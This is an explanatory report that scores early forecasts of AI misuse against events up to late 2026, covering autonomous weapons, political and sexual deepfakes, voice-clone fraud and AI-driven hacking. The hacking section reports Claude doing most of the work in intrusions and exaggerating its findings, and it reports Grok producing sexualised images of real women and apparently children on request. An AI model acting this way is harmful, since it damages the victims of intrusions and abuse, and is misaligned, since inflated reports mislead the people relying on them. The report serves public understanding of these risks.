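| Phalanx, on its automatic setting | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes |
| Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes |
| Kargu-2, in its autonomous mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes, if anyone used that mode |
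| Ukrainian drone with last-mile targeting | Pilot | Pilot | Machine | No |
| Ukrainian long-range drone | Machine, within a set area | Unclear | Machine | Possibly |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Machine | Machine, with an officer's approval | Aircrew | No |

Under the broadest definition, autonomous weapons had existed for decades when the signatories predicted them. Under a narrower definition that covers only weapons that use AI to recognise people, the Kargu-2 qualifies, and it was on sale within about five years of the letter. If the prediction also requires a confirmed case of such a weapon choosing and killing a person, it had not been met by December 2026.

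The table also shows that armies have automated each of the three steps, though usually not all in the same system. Lavender falls outside the definition because an officer approves each name, but few people would call a 20-second approval meaningful control.

### Attacks that nobody has documented

No armed group is known to have used drones that recognise faces to carry out a mass killing like the one in *Slaughterbots*, and there is no documented case of a government using autonomous weapons for ethnic killing. Attackers have done several of the things the signatories feared, but with weapons that people controlled.

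In August 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech in Caracas. In November 2020, Israeli agents killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun mounted on a parked truck. The *New York Times* later reported that a sniper in another country had fired it by satellite link, while software adjusted the aim to compensate for the signal delay. In the Ukrainian province of Kherson, Russian pilots have used small drones to chase civilians on foot, on bicycles and in ambulances. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 people and amounted to crimes against humanity.

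The Kherson attacks are close to what the letter warned about, the use of autonomous weapons to subdue a population. Russia did not need autonomous weapons for the attacks because it had plenty of pilots. Residents hung nets over roads to protect themselves, the sort of simple defence Scharre had in mind.

Cheap piloted drones have therefore made autonomy unnecessary for many purposes, but not for large attacks by small groups. When Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in June 2025 and attacked several air bases, Zelenskyy said it had used about as many pilots as drones. A terrorist cell probably couldn't find that many trained pilots. Software that chose its own targets would remove the need for them, as Brundage and colleagues warned.

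Preset routes can already remove some of the need for a human to control a drone. In January 2018, a month before *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out, 13 home-made drones flew by satellite navigation towards two Russian bases in Syria. They could only fly to fixed coordinates, so they could not have hunted for particular people.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members banned blinding lasers in 1995. At the April 2015 meeting no state said it was pursuing such weapons, though the United States and Israel explicitly kept the option open, according to Human Rights Watch. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames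 India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular for using this rule to hold up progress.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined the weapons, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

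The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was the best chance so far to start negotiations. Most governments there backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). At about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were considering a weaker text, to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

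The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and governments will decide only then whether it should be binding. At the conference, the US argued for voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

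The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It decides by majority, but these resolutions are not binding. The December 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Russia voted against it, while Ukraine, Israel and Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, abstained. The next resolution passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

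### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest dispute in the United States has been over the terms on which Anthropic supplies its Claude models to the military. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them.

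In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. A month later an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

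Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the government to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

### Verdicts on autonomous weapons

| Claim | Horizon | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter: deployment feasible | July 2025 | On time for AI that recognises targets; already present on the broad definition | Close to the quadcopter described |
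| 2015 letter: arms race if a major power pushes ahead | None | Cannot be scored | Right about competition, but jamming in an actual war drove much of it |
| 2015 letter: "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" | None | Cannot be scored | Right about price and mass production, but pilots still choose most targets |
| 2015 letter: assassination, repression, ethnic killing | None | Cannot be scored | The first two happened with piloted drones |
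| 2017 letter: war too fast for people to follow | None | Cannot be scored | Partly right, if the officers' account of Lavender is accurate |
| Brundage and colleagues: one person launches many armed drones | February 2023 | Not yet for AI-guided attacks; still open on the ten-year reading | No documented case |

The feasibility forecast came true much sooner than the forecasts about driverless trucks, partly because armies can tolerate far more failure. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars is worth launching even if it often misses, whereas a truck is useless if it crashes on one journey in a hundred.

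The undated warnings are harder to judge because the campaign may have helped prevent what they described. No treaty was adopted that could have stopped the attacks shown in *Slaughterbots*. But the campaign also tried to make such weapons shameful, and Ukraine's insistence that people make the decisions suggests that it partly succeeded. Shame is unlikely to have deterred terrorists, who more probably lacked the skill or found that guns and ordinary bombs were enough.

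The signatories' main mistake was to expect the harm to come from fully autonomous weapons. The ban they asked for in 2015 would not clearly have covered the piloted drones in Kherson or the target lists in Gaza.

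## Deepfakes in politics, fraud and sexual abuse

Deepfakes are videos, images or recordings that use machine learning to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. In June 2018 a group of AI researchers bet cocktails on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake video of a political candidate would get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it (*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*, 2018). Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics of AI, thought the financial motive for such fakes was obvious and wondered why none had appeared yet.

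The bet was more precise than most forecasts of the period, with a deadline and a threshold that anyone could check. Only the word "debunked" was open to interpretation, since a fact-check can appear within hours and reach almost nobody who saw the fake. No video met the terms, so those who had bet "no" won. The best-known political deepfake of 2018, which showed Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, got millions of views. But Obama wasn't a candidate, and the comedian Jordan Peele, who supplied the voice, revealed the trick in the video itself.

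A similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, covered only national candidates in the United States. The 81 people who answered put the chance at 20%. The event didn't happen, so their Brier score is 0.04, far better than the benchmark of 0.25, though this is only one question. They were less worried than many of the experts whom journalists quoted that summer.

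### The warnings of 2018

Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting forged images, expected deepfakes in the 2018 US midterm elections and again in 2020, according to The Next Web's *Experts warn DeepFakes could influence 2020 US election* (2018). Brundage and colleagues had already described a scenario in which highly realistic videos showed state leaders making inflammatory comments they never made.

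In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the law professors Chesney and Citron explained why elections were especially vulnerable to deepfakes. Voters decide on a fixed day and can't take their decision back, so an attacker can release a fake early enough for it to spread but too late for the victim to disprove it. They wrote, without giving a date, that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

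The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) that forged audio and video, which still looked and sounded wrong to ordinary people, were probably "less than five years away" from fooling them. The estimate came true before the five years ended in July 2023. In 2020 a team at MIT released a fake film of President Nixon announcing the deaths of the Apollo 11 astronauts. Meneses (2021) reports in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* that, of the visitors who took a quiz on the project's website, 49% thought the altered face was real and 65% thought the voice was. Those visitors chose to take part, and the film's makers had professional help. But in March 2023 an AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled thousands of people, and its maker needed only a typed description to produce it.

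### The elections of 2018 and 2020

InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported no credible evidence that deepfakes affected the 2018 midterms. The doctored video that caused a scandal that week did not require AI. The White House press secretary posted a clip of CNN reporter Jim Acosta in which somebody had apparently sped up his arm, so that he looked more aggressive towards an intern.

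John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution expected deepfakes to feature in the 2020 US election campaign, according to Defense One's *How Deepfakes Could Disrupt the 2020 US Election* (2019). Senator Marco Rubio said that threatening the United States had once taken aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, but now took only a realistic fake video. The security company Nisos was among the few that disagreed. A year before the vote, it correctly predicted that disinformation campaigns would not make widespread use of deepfakes. Simple misrepresentations can be far more effective, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021). During one debate, for example, a rumour spread that Joe Biden was wearing a wire, based on a crease in his shirt.

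Meneses thinks the warnings kept deepfakes out of the 2020 election. He says they led Facebook and Twitter to adopt rules against manipulated media, prompted California and Texas to pass laws, and made the public more suspicious. If he is right, the 2018 forecasts were wrong because people acted on them, though he adds that the technology was also still hard to use.

Others replied that propagandists didn't need to be deterred from using deepfakes, because selective editing and plain lies worked well and took less effort. Hwang made a version of this argument in 2020. To make a deepfake, a propagandist had to collect footage of the victim, spend time training a model and risk leaving traces that could identify them.

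Sexual deepfakes offer a rough test of the two explanations. Reddit cracked down on them in early 2018, and California passed a law against them alongside its law on campaign videos, but people still made thousands of them. Such measures are unlikely to have stopped political fakes if they barely slowed sexual ones. The comparison is imperfect because a foreign intelligence service has more to lose from exposure than an anonymous hobbyist. But it supports the view that political operatives avoided deepfakes mainly because they had easier ways to mislead people.

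### From 2022 to 2024

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake of President Zelenskyy on a Ukrainian news site. It showed him telling his soldiers to surrender. The head didn't match the body, and Zelenskyy replied with a real video the same day.

A case in Slovakia came much closer to the attack that Chesney and Citron had described. Two days before the September 2023 election, when Slovak law restricted campaigning, a recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. His party had been near the top of the polls, which disagreed about who was ahead, and it lost by about five points. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the outcome.

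In January 2024 a political consultant paid for thousands of telephone calls in which a clone of Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Biden won it easily. That July Elon Musk shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. X, the social network he owns, counted more than 100 million views. The video's maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post had no such label. The video met the terms of the 2018 bet, more than five years late, only if they are read loosely, because few people can have mistaken it for a real advertisement.

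Researchers who systematically collected cases found less deception than the famous examples suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists, examined 78 political deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 election, and only about 6% involved generative AI. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, likewise concluded that people trying to mislead voters in 2024 still mostly used staged or misrepresented pictures. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study based on interviews and fieldwork, similarly concludes that few people used AI to convince voters of events that had not happened.

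All such counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed. They also depend on journalists, who pay more attention to presidential candidates than to local ones. They are good evidence that there was no flood of successful deepfakes in 2024, but weaker evidence about small races and private messaging groups.

### The US midterms of 2026

By 2025 a deepfake of a politician could reach millions of people with little effort. A fake video of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing invented transport rules passed two million views, according to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025). In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win by a wide margin.

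American campaigns then began to pay for deepfakes openly. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project found more than 220 by mid-October, most of which did not disclose their use of AI (Raw Story (2026), *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*). No federal rule governed AI in political advertising (Dale Leal (2026), *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

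Many of these ads were harder to classify than the forgeries people had feared in 2018. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee showed an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, in an invented scene, reading out posts he really had written. Other ads placed Democrats beside polarising figures such as Hillary Clinton, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

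In the spring, political strategists and experts thought the ads were working (The Express Tribune, 2026). After the Republicans' heavy losses in November, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, found that the ads had not swayed voters. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, but that alone is weak evidence that the ads failed, because he might have won by more without them. Even if AI advertising had a large effect, it did not prevent the losses of the Republicans, who bought most of it.

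The boom does not settle the argument about 2020. It came after deepfakes had become cheap to make, as sceptics of deterrence would expect. But Meta and X had also replaced professional fact-checkers with user-written notes, so Meneses could answer that the deterrent had weakened.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

Chesney and Citron also predicted that once people knew anyone could fake a video, liars could dismiss genuine ones as fake. They called this the "liar's dividend". Brundage and colleagues made the same point without using that term.

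Several people have tried to cast doubt on recordings or photographs by suggesting that AI made them. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers, defending the company in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, suggested that recorded remarks by Musk about Autopilot might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally.

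Sincere doubts about a real video can also do harm. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after President Ali Bongo, whom the public had not seen for months, appeared in a video that looked strange to many viewers. The video was real, but Meneses writes that the soldiers thought it was fake. Bongo had been seriously ill, however, and his long absence might have led to a coup attempt even if nobody had suspected a deepfake.

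In experiments, a team of American political scientists told more than 15,000 people about real scandals and then showed some of them a statement in which the politician called the story false. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video. The team collected its data between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so denying a video may work better now. In other experiments, warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them spot fake ones, so the warnings of 2018 may have added slightly to the problem.

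### Sexual images of women and children

Deepfakes are named after a Reddit user who, in late 2017, put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic actors. Ordinary women became targets within weeks. Chesney and Citron describe a man who made a video of a girl from his high school from about 380 photographs on her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Some of the earliest political deepfakes were also sexual. In April 2018 a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread widely after she criticised the country's ruling party.

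In September 2019 Deeptrace, a company that sold detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent, and all the people in the pornographic videos it analysed were women. Deeptrace looked closely at websites that specialised in such material, which may have raised the share. In 2023 another security company counted about 96,000 videos and put the share at 98%. Such percentages are less useful now that popular apps produce AI videos of every kind, so counts of victims and crimes are a better measure.

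South Korean police recorded about 1,200 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2024, up from 180 the year before. About 80% of the suspects were teenagers, and many of the victims were their classmates or teachers. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes within a year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child abuse, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The true number is higher, because the charity can count only the videos its analysts find.

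The American national centre that collects reports of child abuse material received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI models. Because those reports concern old photographs of real abuse, the total is a poor measure of how many new images people are generating.

The largest single episode began in the last days of 2025, when users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok published the results as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, so many were not nude. The estimate works out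 to about 190 images a minute. At that rate, Grok made as many images every 80 minutes as Deeptrace had found deepfake videos on the whole internet in 2019. X restricted the feature in January, after regulators in several countries had begun investigating.

### What the 2018 documents said about sexual abuse

Brundage and colleagues gave sexual deepfakes one paragraph, added because the videos appeared while they were finishing the report. They treated these as "an early sign" that people would stop trusting video and praised websites for cracking down on them, but did not discuss how the videos affected the women in them. CNAS covered deepfakes under targeted propaganda.

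Chesney and Citron's predictions were much better. Citron had studied online harassment for years, and they expected most victims of fake sex videos to be female, thought the psychological damage could be profound, and foresaw blackmail and lost jobs. But their article has two headings on harm to individuals and nine on harm to society, such as manipulated elections and undermined diplomacy.

The timing explains some of this imbalance. Russia had interfered in the 2016 US election, and, as Meneses notes, people feared that deepfakes would do in 2020 what fake news had done then. Many of the writers were also security specialists. Sexual deepfakes already existed, so writers who wanted to warn about the future looked for other harms.

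They also thought of deepfakes mainly as a way to deceive people, so realism seemed crucial. A political deepfake has to convince many voters while journalists try to expose it, but a sexual one can humiliate its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. People making sexual deepfakes therefore did not have to wait for the technology to become convincing.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

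A fraudster often needs to deceive only one person for a few minutes. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a phone call from someone he believed was his boss at the German parent company. He recognised his boss's slight accent and the melody of his voice. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that the caller had used voice-cloning software. This is usually described as the first such fraud, but the evidence for voice cloning is mostly the insurer's judgement, and a skilled human mimic might also have fooled him.

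In January 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message in Hong Kong about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake, made to look like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The call reassured him, and he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. The police thought the criminals had made the deepfakes from publicly available videos.

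CNAS predicted in 2018 that cheap forgeries would extend phishing from email to phone calls and video conferences. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech, and thought software might eventually pose as someone in a video chat.

The FBI first published a separate total for crimes involving AI in its figures for 2025. It received about 22,000 such complaints, with losses of nearly $900 million, or about 4% of the almost $21 billion in reported losses from internet crime. The total covers every use of AI, including written messages and fake investment schemes, so cloned voices and faces account for only part of it. But the total leaves out victims who never reported the crime or never realised that the voice was synthetic.

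### Verdicts on deepfakes

| Forecast | Horizon | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues: faked videos of political leaders | February 2023 | On time, though the first serious case was crude | Partly right; American campaigns became major producers and no election is known to have turned on a fake |
| Brundage and colleagues: fraud by impersonation | February 2023 | On time for voices; about a year late for video calls, or on time on the ten-year reading | Right about the method and the victims |
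| Chesney and Citron: fake sex videos, mostly of women | None | Already present | Right about the victims |

Chesney and Citron's claim that a fake would eventually tip an election can't be scored, because it has no deadline and nobody can rerun a close race without the fake to see whether the result changes. A fake may have tipped an election in Slovakia, but the five-point margin makes that doubtful.

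American lawmakers dealt with these harms in roughly the order the experts had ranked them. The first federal law on deepfakes, which Trump signed in December 2019, ordered a report on their use by foreign powers, required the government to tell Congress about foreign deepfakes aimed at US elections, and set up a prize for detection technology. Publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent did not become a federal crime until May 2025.

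## Automated hacking and phishing

Forecasters who expected AI cyberattacks in 2017 and 2018 were predicting something that could happen without anyone being able to prove it. A fraudulent email contains far fewer clues that AI made it than a video does, and a company may never learn what software thieves used to steal its customer records.

### The expected end of a trade-off

The trade-off between quality and quantity that Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken is easiest to see in phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away money or a password. Some simple arithmetic shows why the cost of writing matters. A message is worth sending if

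p × V > c

where p is the chance that it fools the recipient, V is what the attacker gains if it does, and c is the cost of preparing it. Suppose a tailored email takes $50 of skilled labour and fools one recipient in 20. It pays only if a victim is worth more than $1,000 (50 ÷ 0.05). If software can write an equally good email for ten cents, it pays to go after anyone worth more than $2. The authors added that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language.

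*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrated the danger with invented cases. In one, software studies the online profile of Jackie, who manages a company's security robot, and works out that she likes model trains. Thieves steal her password after she opens a brochure for a train set. In another, large companies use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and a year or two later criminals use the same methods to spread ransomware, which locks a device until the owner pays. It infects hundreds of millions of phones, laptops and household gadgets, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. The report also predicted that AI would choose targets, avoid detection and react to defenders, and would eventually do all this better than people, "though perhaps not for some time".

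The evidence available in 2018 came from contests and experiments. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven programs attacked each other's software and repaired their own without human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then came last in a contest against 14 human teams. Mayhem relied mainly on older methods of analysing programs, so it was weak evidence about machine learning.

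The evidence on phishing was stronger. In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security company ZeroFox built a program that wrote tailored Twitter messages containing a harmless link. It messaged about 800 people, and 275 of them (34%) clicked. A journalist doing the same job by hand got 49 clicks from 129 people (38%), but the program worked six times as fast.

### A poll that nobody can score

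Brundage and colleagues cited a poll from the 2017 Black Hat security conference to show that real attacks were close. They wrote that 62% of respondents believed AI "will be used for attacks within the next 12 months". The pollster, Cylance (2017), reported the same belief in the summary of *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword*, but reported in the detailed findings only that 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for offensive purposes. Cylance had asked 100 people, and it sold AI-based protection, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* noted.

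On the weaker wording, the forecast can't fail, because something can be highly possible and still not happen. On the stronger wording, one documented attack by the summer of 2018 would prove it right, but the lack of one wouldn't prove it wrong. In November 2017 the security company Darktrace told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had caught an attack in India that used rudimentary machine learning. Darktrace sold AI defences itself, and it did not name the victim, so outsiders can't check its account. If the account is right, the forecast came true within four months. Treated as a probability, the 62% would then have a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.38 if no such attack took place by the deadline.

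Other polls of the time have the same weakness. Webroot's *More Than 90 Percent of Cybersecurity Professionals Concerned About Cybercriminals Using AI* puts the share worried about AI attacks at 91%, but that doesn't show how many expected them. Three-quarters of its American respondents did predict that within three years their companies would be unable to protect their digital assets without AI. By then most security products contained some machine learning, so few companies can have tested whether they could protect themselves without it.

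### What was on record by February 2023

Little evidence of AI in real cyberattacks emerged during the five years the Malicious Use report covered, apart from the cloned-voice fraud of 2019. In 2020 Europol, a UN crime research institute and the security company Trend Micro reviewed criminals' use of AI. They found some narrow tools on sale, such as a program that used neural networks to solve the puzzles that keep bots off websites. Most of the more alarming uses they described existed only as research or possibilities.

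ChatGPT came out three months before the forecast period ended. In January 2023 the security company Check Point reported that users of criminal forums were showing off malicious programs they said they had made with ChatGPT. Some of these users apparently had little programming experience. Check Point did not link the programs to any victim.

The first detailed evidence about skilled attackers came a year after the deadline. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mostly for routine work such as translation, research and fixing code. Microsoft had seen no especially novel attacks.

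The companies knew this because the groups were using OpenAI's own service, which keeps records. Before chatbots, an attacker who used machine learning would usually have run it privately. The scarcity of reports up to 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that attackers weren't using AI, and part of the apparent surge since then comes from AI providers being able to monitor their customers. Attackers who run freely downloadable models on their own machines are as hard to observe as before.

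### Measured effects on phishing

Several teams have compared AI-written phishing with the work of skilled people. In 2023, Stephanie Carruthers's team at IBM sent test emails to 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues published a test in which AI researched each target online before writing to them.

| Test | People tested | Clicked on AI's message | Clicked on a person's message |
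|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFox, 2016 | About 950 Twitter users | 34% | 38% |
| IBM, 2023 | 1,600 employees | 11% | 14% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 volunteers | 54% | 54% |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the messages and the people differed. Heiding's groups had about 25 people each, so the true difference between AI and the experts could be 20 points or more in either direction, even though they tied. Both got more clicks than a generic phishing email, which 12% of recipients clicked on, and that gap is too large to be chance.

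In the IBM test, ChatGPT produced a phishing email in five minutes, while Carruthers's team normally needed about 16 hours. An attacker who uses ChatGPT therefore saves more than 99% of the time but gets about a fifth fewer clicks.

Phishing losses did not jump after 2022, at least at first, which suggests that the difficulty of writing the messages was not the main limit on phishing. Americans reported losing about $2.7 billion in 2022 to criminals who impersonate bosses or suppliers by email, and about $2.8 billion in 2024. These figures may miss some of the harm, because many victims never report the crime and the criminals may have switched to other frauds. But even after a victim clicks, the criminal still has to get the money out of a bank and launder it, and language models help less with that.

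### Intrusions run mostly by AI

Anthropic published the first detailed accounts of AI carrying out most of a cyberattack. In August 2025 it reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it described a larger campaign, detected in mid-September, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per target.

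Anthropic named no victims, and outside researchers complained that it had released too little detail for them to check its account. The company also had a commercial interest in presenting Claude as powerful. But it admitted that spies had misused its product, and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. China denied involvement. The account is good evidence that AI could run most of an intrusion by late 2025, but weaker evidence about who was behind it.

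By the end of 2026 AI could do considerably more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title broke in on every completed run without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

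Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The paper also lists reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The test therefore shows what the models can do if nobody interferes, which is close to what "technically possible" meant in the 2018 forecast.

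### The rise of late 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and defence within months. Software makers were soon issuing security patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Six weeks later Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an unprecedented increase in attacks in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which reported his warning, said experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws.

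On 24 November the same agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported victims in several sectors. One October attack, which reportedly used AI, had compromised the European Commission. The rise had apparently begun around the time officials were still saying they couldn't see one. Even a well-informed agency learned of it weeks late, which is a reason to distrust any confident statement that AI attacks are not happening.

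American agencies reported the same pattern. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. A presidential order requires the bureau to write "super intelligence" for AI, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The week of the notice, the federal cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not name the targets or the culprits, and neither agency published a count of attacks.

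Businesses in Japan must report serious leaks of personal data. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly totals for unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

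Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the entire previous financial year, or three to four a day. The regulator's figures leave out banks and telecoms companies, so the true number of incidents may be higher. But a company and its contractor may both report the same incident, so one attack on a widely used supplier could produce dozens of reports. The table also does not identify the cause. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and the timing fits the British and American accounts, but nobody has published the share of attacks that involved AI.

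### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

This objection applies to anyone who expected AI to invent unstoppable attacks, but not to the 2018 report. The first change Brundage and colleagues predicted was that existing threats would grow because skilled labour would become cheaper. Even the ransomware in their hypothetical scenario mostly failed against fully updated computers. An attack that a careful organisation could have prevented does as much damage to a careless one as an unstoppable attack would. There are many careless organisations,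 and many of them had survived because no human attacker had found the time to look for their mistakes.

A second reassuring argument relies on counts of software flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so most of the new ones have harmed nobody.

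But the total number of recorded flaws doubled while the share exploited held steady, so the number exploited doubled too. At 1.4%, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The share also excludes attacks that don't need a software flaw. According to the NCSC, for example, AI can now find in minutes a key that somebody forgot to remove, and lists of software flaws don't include such mistakes.

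### What defenders gained

Brundage and colleagues called AI "one of our best hopes" for defence against automated hacking, though not a panacea. They predicted that software companies could use it to find flaws before criminals did, and this has happened. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones, before the faulty version reached the public. A successor to DARPA's 2016 contest ended in August 2025. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

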